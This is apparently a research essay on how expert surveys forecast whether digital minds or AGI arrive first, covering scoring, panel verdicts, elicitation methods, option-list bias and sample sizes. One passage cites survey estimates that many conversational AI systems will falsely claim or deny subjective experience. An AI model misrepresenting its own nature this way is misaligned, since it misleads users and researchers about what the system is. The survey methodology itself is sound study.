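Karger and colleagues checked that each respondent's probabilities for the three scenarios added up to 100% and that the forecasts within the scenarios fitted the overall forecast. For example, someone who expects 2% growth in every scenario can't expect 4% overall. They invited respondents whose answers failed a check to revise them. If a respondent didn't, they removed or kept the forecasts depending on which check had failed. After the checks, 60 of the 69 economists but only 226 of the 401 members of the public remained in the results on labour force participation. The corrections made little difference to the group forecasts.

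Economists' median forecasts for the individual scenarios are consistent with their median overall forecast. Their median growth forecasts up to 2029 were 2.0% for slow progress, 2.6% for moderate progress and 3.3% for rapid progress. Weighting these by the average probabilities of the scenarios gives about 2.5%, the same as the median overall forecast. This is only a rough check, because it mixes medians with means.

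Individuals did less well on a stricter test that also used their uncertainty. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 40% chance and, if it happens, gives growth above 8% a 10% chance. Their overall chance of growth above 8% must be at least 4%, since rapid progress alone contributes that much. If their overall forecast gives it only 1%, their answers are inconsistent whatever they forecast for the other scenarios. Karger and colleagues checked the distributions they had fitted and found contradictions like this in 11% to 21% of economists' forecasts, depending on the question and the date. Superforecasters tended to have fewer and the public more. Some of these contradictions may come from the fitted curves and not from what people believe. Even so, these respondents had spent about eight hours on the survey and had been able to correct their answers, whereas Caviola and Saad's median respondent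 spent 68 minutes on a less familiar subject.

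## What changes when experts must predict or judge what other experts think?

Researchers can check a prediction of what other experts will say, which they can't do with a forecast of when digital minds will exist. The drawback is that the prediction is partly about people, so it can be right even if the person who made it knows nothing about consciousness. Someone who expects a panel to declare a system conscious may also think the panel will be wrong.

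### Forecasts that nobody can score

The usual way to score a probability forecast is to square its distance from what happened:

(p − o)²

Here p is the forecast, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The median forecast of 40% for digital minds by 2040 will score 0.36 if they exist by then and 0.16 if they don't. But calculating the score requires knowing whether digital minds exist, and there is no accepted test for that. According to a comment in Caviola and Saad's survey, we currently lack reliable ways to detect subjective experience in artificial systems.

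Asking the systems themselves wouldn't help much. Under the 2040 scenario, the median respondent expected 14% of conversational AI systems without subjective experience to claim falsely and systematically that they have it, and 11.5% of digital minds to deny falsely that they do. If there were a million conversational systems without experience and 10,000 digital minds, there would be 140,000 false claims of experience and at most 8,850 true ones. Only about 6% of the systems claiming experience would be right.

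When survey designers can't test experts' answers directly, they have two substitutes. They can ask respondents to predict their colleagues' answers to the same survey, and check the predictions as soon as the survey closes. Or they can ask respondents to predict what a panel of experts will later conclude, and treat the panel's conclusion as the outcome.

### Predicting colleagues' answers

Caviola and Saad asked respondents to predict the median forecast for digital minds by 2040 among the other experts in their group. Part of respondents' pay depended on how accurate these predictions were.

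| Group | Average prediction | Actual group median |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds researchers | 42% | 50.5% |
| AI research and policy experts | 32% | 50% |
| Philosophers, scientists and social scientists | 33.2% | 35% |
| People with no specific expertise | 32% | 31.5% |
| Professional forecasters | 30.4% | 15% |

AI experts underestimated their colleagues' median by 18 percentage points, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain (p = 0.01). The digital minds researchers' smaller gap could easily be due to chance. The forecasters overestimated how seriously their colleagues took early digital minds by about a factor of two, but there were only seven forecasters.

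Caviola and Saad call the philosophers and scientists remarkably accurate. I think this gives them too much credit, because the average predictions of four of the five groups lie within three points of one another, while those groups' actual medians range from 15% to 50%. The philosophers and scientists may have done well mainly because their group's median happened to be close to what most groups predicted. An accurate average can also hide large individual errors. If half of a group predicts 10% and the other half 60%, the average is 35%, though nobody's prediction was close to that.

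Several things could explain why AI experts' predictions were too low. Caviola and Saad suggest that respondents may have thought they had special information or that their colleagues were too conservative. People who expect digital minds soon may also keep quiet about it at work, which would make the view seem rarer than it is. Or respondents may have pictured their whole profession and forgotten that people who take digital minds seriously were more likely to be in the sample.

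The last explanation shows why accuracy is hard to interpret. Two comments were about who would take the survey. One respondent expected digital minds researchers to give high estimates because people choose that field if they find it plausible. Another thought social scientists were generally too sceptical, but that the less sceptical ones would be more likely to take part. Both are sensible ways to predict the answers without considering whether computers can feel. Similarly, a sociologist could predict how many bishops at a synod believe in God, but her accuracy would not be evidence that God exists.

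Still, someone who understands why colleagues disagree might be better at both predicting their answers and weighing their arguments. Caviola and Saad therefore tested whether the most accurate predictors had different views about digital minds. They scored how well each respondent predicted colleagues' answers to two questions, the one about 2040 and one about how many citizens would believe in digital minds ten years after the first one. They then compared these scores with about 50 other answers.

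Experts who best predicted their peers' answers gave digital minds a slightly higher chance of arriving before AGI, but the correlation was only 0.22 on a scale from −1 to 1 and could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Four of the 50 or so correlations were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce two or three, and none remained significant after Caviola and Saad corrected for the number of tests. Three of the four were about how fast digital minds will multiply. The top quarter of predictors gave a median of two years for digital minds to match a billion humans' welfare capacity, compared with five years for all respondents. This pattern may be real, but the three correlations come from versions of one question, so they add little support to each other. Caviola and Saad also warn that good predictors may only have been good at working out who else was in the sample.

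### A vote share reported as a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute has used the other substitute, a later verdict by its own panel. Most of the panel's early questions were about facts anyone will be able to look up, such as AI's share of US electricity use in 2030. Overall AI progress is harder to measure, so in the first wave, in summer 2025, the institute described three scenarios: slow, moderate and rapid progress through the end of 2030. It then asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

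Experts' average answer was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. When the institute first released the white paper *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* in November 2025, it presented these numbers as probabilities, reporting that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario.

But a predicted share of the vote isn't a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 95% sure that she will win. To get from beliefs about AI to the answer the institute asked for, a respondent had to estimate how likely rapid progress is, estimate how many panelists would choose "rapid" if it happened and if it didn't, and then combine these numbers:

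expected share = P(rapid) × share if rapid + P(not rapid) × share if not rapid

These three invented respondents all arrive at 23%:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 5% | 42% | 22% | 23% |
| Ben | 25% | 80% | 4% | 23% |
| Cleo | 40% | 56% | 1% | 23% |

For Ben, the calculation is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 4% = 23%. Ada thinks rapid progress is very unlikely but expects many panelists to see it anyway. Cleo thinks rapid progress is eight times as likely as Ada does, but expects the panel to be slow to admit it. The share must equal the probability only if the respondent expects every panelist to choose "rapid" when progress is rapid and none to choose it otherwise.

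The chance that most panelists will choose "rapid" is different again. It is 25% for Ben, 40% for Cleo and zero for Ada, who never expects more than 42% to choose it.

It is also unclear whether Ben should answer 23%, because he expects the share to be either 80% or 4%. The institute scored answers by squared error, and under that rule the average of the possible shares, 23%, gives the best expected score. If it had scored them by absolute error, Ben should have answered 4%, the much likelier share. Few people work this out in the middle of a survey, especially after reading more than three pages of scenarios. At least one superforecaster on the panel has said that he misread the question. Some respondents probably gave their own probability of rapid progress, and the white paper's description would happen to be correct for those answers.

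Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the problem within days of the release. She first objected that choosing a scenario meant only that it was the best match out of three, which the white paper's authors accepted, and then that the numbers were vote shares. Another member, titotal, raised the second objection with the institute and later published a detailed explanation. By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the white paper and its forum announcement, which now state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

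The correction fixed the description, but nobody can recover the missing probabilities from the answers. Economists in the later survey by Karger and colleagues gave much the same rapid scenario an average probability of 14%. This result fits the idea that a vote share overstates small probabilities, because a few panelists may choose "rapid" whatever happens. But different people answered that survey, so the gap isn't clear evidence of a wording effect.

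Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the white paper, defended asking about the panel because the institute wants to learn which forecasters are accurate. People may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI progressed, but the institute can count the panel's votes. He also argued that a stubborn panelist who will say "rapid" no matter what can still usefully predict what the others will say. These are good reasons to ask about the panel, but Ada and Cleo show why a forecast of its votes can't replace a forecaster's own opinion. Karger added that the mistake had no large effect on the white paper's main findings, which is fair, since it concerned one of 18 questions.

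### The panel's date for AGI

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute did ask the panel for a probability about AGI, but it was still the probability that a majority of the panel would reach a particular verdict.

The institute defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
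- Running it costs at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Unlike Caviola and Saad's definition, this one leaves out physical work. A footnote in the same announcement instead describes AGI as a commercial system that exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best human is harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile, so the two descriptions could lead to different forecast dates.

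The experts' median forecast was an 80% chance of such a verdict before 2100. If there is one, their median year for it was 2050, with median years of 2039 and 2065 for the 25% and 75% points. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. In its heading, the institute shortens this to a median forecast that AGI "will occur by 2050", leaving out both the condition and the panel's verdict.

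For a person whose beliefs exactly match the experts' medians, each unconditional chance is 0.8 times the conditional one:

| | If there is a majority verdict before 2100 | Over all futures |
|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

This person's unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance, q, satisfies:

0.80 × q = 0.50, so q = 0.625

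The year they are looking for is therefore the 62.5th percentile of the conditional distribution. It falls between 2050, the 50th percentile, and 2065, the 75th. Linear interpolation gives about 2057, seven years after the date in the heading.

The gap between the conditional and unconditional dates grows quickly as the chance of a verdict falls. Someone who gave a 60% chance but the same conditional years would reach their unconditional median only at the 83rd percentile of those years, which comes after 2065. Someone who gave less than 50% would have no unconditional median before 2100, even though their conditional answer was still 2050. The experts' actual median unconditional date could also differ from 2057, because the published medians don't show which answers came from the same person.

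The date is also when the panel agrees that AGI exists, which might be years after AGI arrives, or before it if panelists are too easily impressed. The definition limits this problem because people can measure performance and cost, but somebody still has to decide which tasks are economically useful and whether a system beats good professionals at 90% of them. The institute planned its monthly surveys only up to 2028, so a verdict in 2050 would require someone to keep the panel going or recruit a new one, whose members might have different standards.

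### A verdict on consciousness

Suppose that the institute asked its panel the same kind of question about digital minds. The chance of a positive verdict by 2040 would be:

P(majority says yes) = P(digital minds exist) × P(yes, if they exist) + P(they don't) × P(yes, if they don't)

Two invented respondents, Dora and Emil, could give the same forecast for opposite reasons.

| | Dora | Emil |
|---|---|---|
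| Chance that digital minds exist by 2040 | 60% | 5% |
| Chance of a "yes" verdict if they do | 50% | 70% |
| Chance of a "yes" verdict if they don't | 5% | 30% |
| Forecast of a "yes" verdict | 32% | 32% |
| Chance that they exist, after a "yes" verdict | 94% | 11% |

Dora believes digital minds are likely but expects experts to be cautious. Emil thinks they almost certainly won't exist but expects talkative machines to fool many experts. If the panel said yes in 2040, both would receive the same score for their forecasts. Dora would then put the probability that digital minds exist at about 94%, while Emil would put it at about 11%.

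Nobody could show either of them to be wrong about how reliable the panel is, because there are no computers that everybody knows to be conscious or unconscious on which to test it. Doctors can find out how often a medical test gives false alarms by using it on people whose condition they know from other evidence. Critics could also check a disputed verdict on AGI by giving the system more work and seeing how well it does.

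A panel's verdict on consciousness would reflect which theories its members accept, how they interpret the machines' behaviour, and how much evidence they require. It could change from no to yes without any change in the machines, for example if computational functionalism became more popular. It would also depend heavily on who is on the panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes its experts as mainly computer scientists, economists, people from the AI industry and policy specialists. They are reasonable judges of whether a machine can do office work, but few are likely to have studied consciousness. Some work for AI companies, which might have to treat their products very differently if the verdict were yes.

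An expert verdict could still matter a great deal, because governments and companies may act on it long before anyone can prove it, but it might not persuade the public. Caviola and Saad cite a 2025 study by Ladak and Caviola in which people imagined that all relevant experts considered certain very human-like AI systems definitely conscious. Most still doubted that these systems would have much subjective experience.

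Using experts' verdicts to decide whether digital minds or AGI came first could reverse the true order. Experts would probably take longer to recognise a digital mind than AGI, because people can see what a machine can do. When Caviola and Saad asked respondents to assume that the first digital mind had been created ten years earlier, the median respondent thought only 60% of citizens would believe that digital minds exist. Suppose digital minds arrive in 2035 and AGI in 2038, and that a panel needs two years to agree about AGI but twenty to agree about digital minds. The panel would recognise AGI in 2040 and digital minds in 2055, so a forecaster who had correctly predicted that digital minds would come first would be marked wrong. The opposite mistake is also possible, if experts credit charming chatbots with feelings that the chatbots lack.

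## How could the question be asked so that the answers can be compared?

Answers to the ordering question would be easier to compare if respondents divided 100% among all the possible outcomes. The question should also define AGI with a number and ask for separate answers with and without the welfare floor. Risk analysts have methods that help experts understand a question and notice contradictions in their answers, though they cannot show who is right about consciousness. New wording may introduce its own biases, so researchers should test it on randomly assigned groups.

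### A draft of the question

The questionnaire would begin with two definitions. A digital mind is any computer system with subjective experience, including any that exist already. AGI is a single AI system that can do at least 90% of the tasks people were paid to do in 2025, at least as well as a typical worker, whether or not employers use it. The question could then read:

> Please divide 100% among these five possibilities. Do not assume that digital minds or AGI will ever arrive, or that there will be no catastrophe.
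>
> 1. A digital mind exists first, and AGI arrives later.
> 2. A digital mind exists at some point, and AGI never arrives.
> 3. The first AGI is itself the first digital mind.
> 4. AGI arrives first, and a digital mind exists later.
> 5. No digital mind ever exists.

Respondents would answer twice, once counting all digital minds and once counting only those with roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare or more. Caviola and Saad used the same format, with a "never" option, to ask which type of digital mind would come first.

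Adding the probabilities of options 1 and 2 gives the chance that digital minds come before AGI in the ordinary sense. Keeping the two options separate lets a reader leave out futures without AGI. Option 3 needs a rule for systems that developers improve gradually. If an early version can feel but can't yet do 90% of the tasks, it should count as a separate system, so option 1 is the right choice.

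Option 5 covers both futures in which only AGI arrives and futures in which neither does. A separate question about whether AGI will ever arrive would distinguish them without a sixth option. If someone gives AGI a 90% chance of ever arriving, and their answers for options 1, 3 and 4 add up to 65%, the remaining 25% is the chance they give to only AGI arriving.

Experts' forecasts depend heavily on the percentage of human tasks that the definition of AGI requires. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 and asked about several thresholds. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that a single system would be able to do 90% of human tasks within 32.5 years, and 99% of them within 50 years. For a collection of specialised systems, the median for 90% of tasks was 25 years. These forecasts are very old by now,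 but the gaps between them show why a question should state both the percentage and whether a single system must do all of those tasks. Using the 90% threshold would also make the answers easier to compare with those from this survey and the one by Zhang and colleagues.

AI researchers would probably seldom choose option 2. Only 8 of the 164 people who completed the 2018 survey gave answers that Gruetzemacher and colleagues interpreted as "never" for a single system at the 90% threshold. But people who expect a catastrophe or a permanent ban might give this option more weight, and without it they would have to guess which other option covers those outcomes.

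### One respondent's answers

Suppose a respondent, Hanna, has already given a 70% chance that a digital mind with a human welfare capacity will ever exist. The table shows her answers to the new question before and after she revises them.

| | All digital minds, first answers | With the welfare floor, first answers | All digital minds, revised | With the welfare floor, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
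| Digital mind first, AGI later | 25% | 30% | 35% | 20% |
| Digital mind, but never AGI | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| First AGI is the first digital mind | 15% | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| AGI first, digital mind later | 35% | 35% | 25% | 35% |
| No digital mind ever | 20% | 20% | 20% | 30% |

Each column adds up to 100%, but Hanna's first answers contain two contradictions. She gave "digital mind first, AGI later" a higher chance with the welfare floor (30%) than without it (25%), although every system that meets the floor also counts without it. She also gave "no digital mind ever" 20% with the floor, which implies an 80% chance that one will exist, but she had earlier said 70%.

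The survey software would show Hanna each pair of numbers and prompt her to change one of them or explain why both are right, much as Karger and colleagues did in their survey about the economy. It shouldn't correct the numbers automatically, because it can't determine which one she means. In this example, Hanna realises she forgot about simple systems that might feel pain, so she raises the 25% to 35% and lowers the 30% to 20%. The researchers should also keep her first answers, so readers can see how much the revisions changed the results.

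A dated forecast for AGI would also allow a check against the lower limit described earlier. If Hanna gave digital minds that meet the floor a 45% chance by 2040 and AGI a 15% chance, the limit would be 30%. Her revised answers give only 25%, so the software would prompt her again.

Her revised answers also show how much the original question left open. With the welfare floor, the same beliefs could have led Hanna to answer 25%, or 20% if she left out futures without AGI. If she had also assumed that digital minds will arrive, the two answers would have been 36% and 29%.

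### Three methods for questioning experts

*Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) compares three methods that the European Food Safety Authority recommends for turning experts' knowledge into probabilities. O'Hagan helped develop one of them, the Sheffield method.

In the Sheffield method, a facilitator works with about four to eight experts, ideally in the same room. The experts read a dossier of evidence, practise on an example and agree on exactly what the question means. According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), they also declare any vested interests. This step would matter for anyone employed by an AI company.

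Each expert then privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, followed by a median and quartiles. Starting with the extremes discourages overconfidence, and the facilitator suggests no numbers that might act as anchors. The experts reveal their answers and discuss why they differ. Finally, they agree on the probabilities that a "rational impartial observer" might hold after listening to them, so they don't have to pretend to share one opinion.

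In 2014, O'Hagan used this method in a workshop with five experts to forecast how common long-term illnesses would be among people over 85 in 2035. Training and reviewing the evidence took the whole morning. If Caviola and Saad had put their 64 respondents into groups of four to eight, they would have needed 8 to 16 workshops. Video calls would make this easier. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of clinical trials, recommends them for experts who live far apart. More than half of the publications it covers used some version of the Sheffield method, including those about rare diseases, where experts are also scarce.

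The Delphi method is easier to use with a large group. Experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again. This prevents senior people from dominating, but it also gives the experts less chance to notice a misunderstanding. When the food safety authority first tried a version of Delphi that asks for probabilities, it emailed the experts detailed instructions. Their answers showed that they had either not read the instructions or not fully understood them.

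Roger Cooke's method gives some experts more weight than others. Besides the main questions, the experts answer test questions whose true answers the facilitator knows. They usually give a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. With 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain about 18 of the true values. An expert whose ranges contain only 10 gets less weight. *Had enough of experts?* (2024) explains that the weights also depend on how informative the answers are, so experts can't earn a high weight just by giving enormous ranges.

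Nobody knows which method is the most accurate. Some evidence suggests that Cooke's weights work better than equal weights, but O'Hagan points out that it comes from testing how well they predict the answers to further test questions, not to the questions the experts were recruited to answer.

A two-round online survey seems the most practical way to ask the ordering question. Respondents would answer privately, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again. A small Sheffield-style workshop could settle the definitions beforehand.

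### What fails when nobody can score the answers

Cooke's method is affected most, because its test questions should resemble the main one. Researchers could write test questions about AI capabilities, but not about which systems feel something. Experts who are good at forecasting AGI would therefore get more weight on the whole question, even though they might have no insight into the half about feeling.

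Even test questions about capabilities can be hard to use. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked experts for the probabilities of four near-term AI milestones, including the arrival of self-driving cars. Some of the outcomes weren't yet known when they analysed the survey, so they tried "naïve calibration", which meant singling out the 41 of 157 experts who had answered 0% or 100% to at least one question, reasoning that nobody without inside information can be certain about the future. The results were inconclusive.

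The same approach would be a mistake for the ordering question, where the largest group of respondents answered 0% or close to it. Giving less weight to people who are certain that no computer can feel anything would penalise them for a philosophical position rather than for poor forecasting.

One of the Sheffield method's useful challenges would not work for digital minds. The facilitator asks the experts to imagine hearing that the true value lies just outside their plausible range. If they would believe the report, their range is too narrow. But if somebody reported that the first digital mind had appeared in 2029, any expert could reasonably reply that there is no reliable way to know. The "rational impartial observer" is also less helpful here. If half of a group answers 0% and the other half 50%, a compromise of 25% hides the disagreement readers most need to know about. Publishing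 the individual answers would be better.

Respondents' answers may move closer together in the second round of a Delphi survey because respondents learned something or because they want to fit in. When the true answer becomes known, researchers can check whether the group moved towards it. They may never be able to check this for digital minds, so agreement in the second round would be weak evidence. But training, agreed definitions, written reasons and consistency checks don't depend on knowing the true answer, and they would help with most of the problems in the original survey.

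### How the list of options can change the answers

People tend to spread probability too evenly over the options they see. Psychologists call this partition dependence, because the answers depend on how a question divides up the possibilities. *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Fox and Rottenstreich, 2003) gives the example of asking whether Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week. That wording suggests two possibilities, yes and no, so someone who knows nothing about the weather may start from 1/2. Asking for the chance that the hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven possibilities and a starting point of 1/7.

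In one of their experiments, people read part of a recommendation letter and estimated a job applicant's chance of success. The median estimate was 40% when the wording suggested two outcomes and 23% when it suggested one outcome per applicant. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated several of the experiments with 603 Americans. They found a weaker effect in most of the tests of probability judgement, including the job applicant test. They did not find consistent support for an effect on which bets people choose.

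Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found the bias even among leading decision analysts, though it was smaller among people who knew more about the subject. Few people know much about when computers will become conscious, so the bias could be fairly large here.

A simple model treats each answer as a mixture of what the person believes and an even split. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a model of this general kind to look for ways of reducing the bias. Suppose the even split gets a weight of 20%, and someone really gives digital minds a 15% chance of coming first. With only "before AGI" and "not before AGI" to choose from, the person would answer:

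0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 50% = 22%

With five options, two of which have digital minds coming first, the even split puts 40% on those two, and the answers for them would add up to 20%. Without option 2, only one of the four remaining options would have digital minds coming first, and the answer for it would be 17%. Adding an option for completeness can therefore raise the total for digital minds coming first by three percentage points without anyone changing their mind.

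The original survey may have had this bias too. Its question suggested two possibilities, before AGI or not, so some respondents who answered around 50% may have started there and hardly adjusted. If so, their answers should fall well below 50% in a version with five options.

Every list of options divides up the possibilities somehow, so researchers can't remove the bias by finding a neutral one. They can measure it by giving half of the respondents a two-step version of the question. That group would first estimate the chance that a digital mind will ever exist and then, assuming one will, divide 100% among the possible orders. Multiplying the two sets of answers gives probabilities for the same five options. If the two groups' averages are very different, readers should treat the results as a range.

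### A randomised test of the wording

Researchers could randomly assign new respondents to get either the original question or the list of five options, to find out how much the original format mattered. Both groups should get the same definitions and the same welfare floor. Researchers would then compare the mean answer to the original question with the mean total for options 1 and 2. A third group could get the original question with an added sentence telling them not to assume that either technology will arrive. This would show whether any difference came from the clearer instruction or from the list.

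The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / d²

SD is the standard deviation of the answers, and d is the smallest difference the researchers want to detect. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. In Caviola and Saad's survey, the standard deviation was 24.2 points, so detecting a 10-point difference takes about 92 people per group, or 184 for two groups and 276 for three. Splitting 64 respondents into two groups of 32 would reliably detect only differences of about 17 points or more.

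Comparing means may also miss an effect of the wording, because the original answers formed two clusters. A new wording might mainly lead people who would have answered near 0% to give a higher number. If 40% of respondents answer near 0% with the old wording and 25% do with the new one, detecting this difference would take about 150 people per group.

Studying the welfare floor would take a much smaller sample, because each respondent answers the question both with and without it. If the correlation between the two answers is 0.7, about 28 people in total could be enough to detect an average difference of 10 points. The floor changes what the question is about, so respondents should see both versions and be able to think about the difference. Comparing formats still requires separate groups.

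### Finding enough respondents

There are probably too few specialists for a test of this size. Caviola and Saad recruited only 18 digital minds researchers, and a survey of 184 would need about ten times as many. Running the experiment every year with 64 people would give 192 answers after three years. Opinions may change, but they should change in both groups, so the comparison would remain fair. But many of the same people would probably take part each year, and their repeated answers would add much less information than answers from new people.

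AI researchers would be much easier to recruit. About 6% of those whom Dreksler and colleagues reached took part for $50, so 184 answers would require roughly 3,000 invitations and $9,200. But most of these researchers will have thought only briefly about consciousness, and partition dependence is stronger among people who know less, so the test would probably overstate how much the wording affects specialists. The choice of AI researchers also matters. In the 2018 survey, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that people at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates and were less uncertain than people at two more general conferences.

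A sensible compromise is to test the wording on a large sample of AI researchers, philosophers and cognitive scientists, then give the best version to all the specialists, a smaller group. The first stage would show how wording affects answers, and the second would show what the best-informed people think. Researchers should report the two groups' forecasts separately, because a combined average would mostly reflect the groups' relative sizes.

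### Caviola and Saad's proposals

Caviola and Saad suggest, among other improvements, that later surveys ask for forecasts that assume AGI arrives by a certain year. This could be the most useful addition to the ordering question, because it would separate disagreement about digital minds from disagreement about AGI timelines. The added question would work better with an exact year than with a deadline such as "by 2040".

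Suppose two people agree that digital minds have a 15% chance of coming first if AGI arrives in 2030, 30% if it arrives in 2040 and 45% if it arrives in 2060. For simplicity, they consider only these three years.

| | AGI in 2030 | AGI in 2040 | AGI in 2060 | Digital minds first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects AGI soon | 40% | 40% | 20% | 27% |
| Expects AGI later | 10% | 30% | 60% | 38% |

The last column multiplies each chance of AGI by the matching chance that digital minds come first, and adds up the results. These people's answers to the original question would differ by 11 points, while their answers to the conditional questions would show that they disagree only about AGI. Readers could also replace the AGI forecasts with newer ones without running the survey again.

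Caviola and Saad also propose short-term questions whose answers researchers can check, such as whether digital minds' rights will become politically salient within two years. "Politically salient" would need a verifiable definition, such as a national parliament having voted on a bill about those rights. Accurate answers would show who understands the politics of digital minds, but not who is right about which systems have experiences.

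They also suggest showing experts the main arguments from the literature before asking for their views. They propose this for two other topics, including whether some digital minds could have a far greater capacity for welfare than humans. Respondents doubted this but said little about the published arguments for it, so it was unclear whether they had rejected those arguments or never seen them. A short dossier of arguments could also be used for the ordering question, since only a few respondents gave reasons for expecting digital minds first. It would have to present both sides fairly to avoid introducing a framing effect of its own.

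They also suggest letting respondents give a range of probabilities instead of a single number. This would help interpret answers around 50%. A respondent who writes "45% to 55%" has a fairly definite view, while one who writes "5% to 95%" is saying they don't know.

All of this takes time, and the original survey was already long. The draft question alone asks for ten numbers instead of one. Caviola and Saad recommend that future surveys cover fewer topics. A survey about which comes first could leave out most of the questions about the decade after the first digital mind, such as which countries and organisations will produce digital minds.
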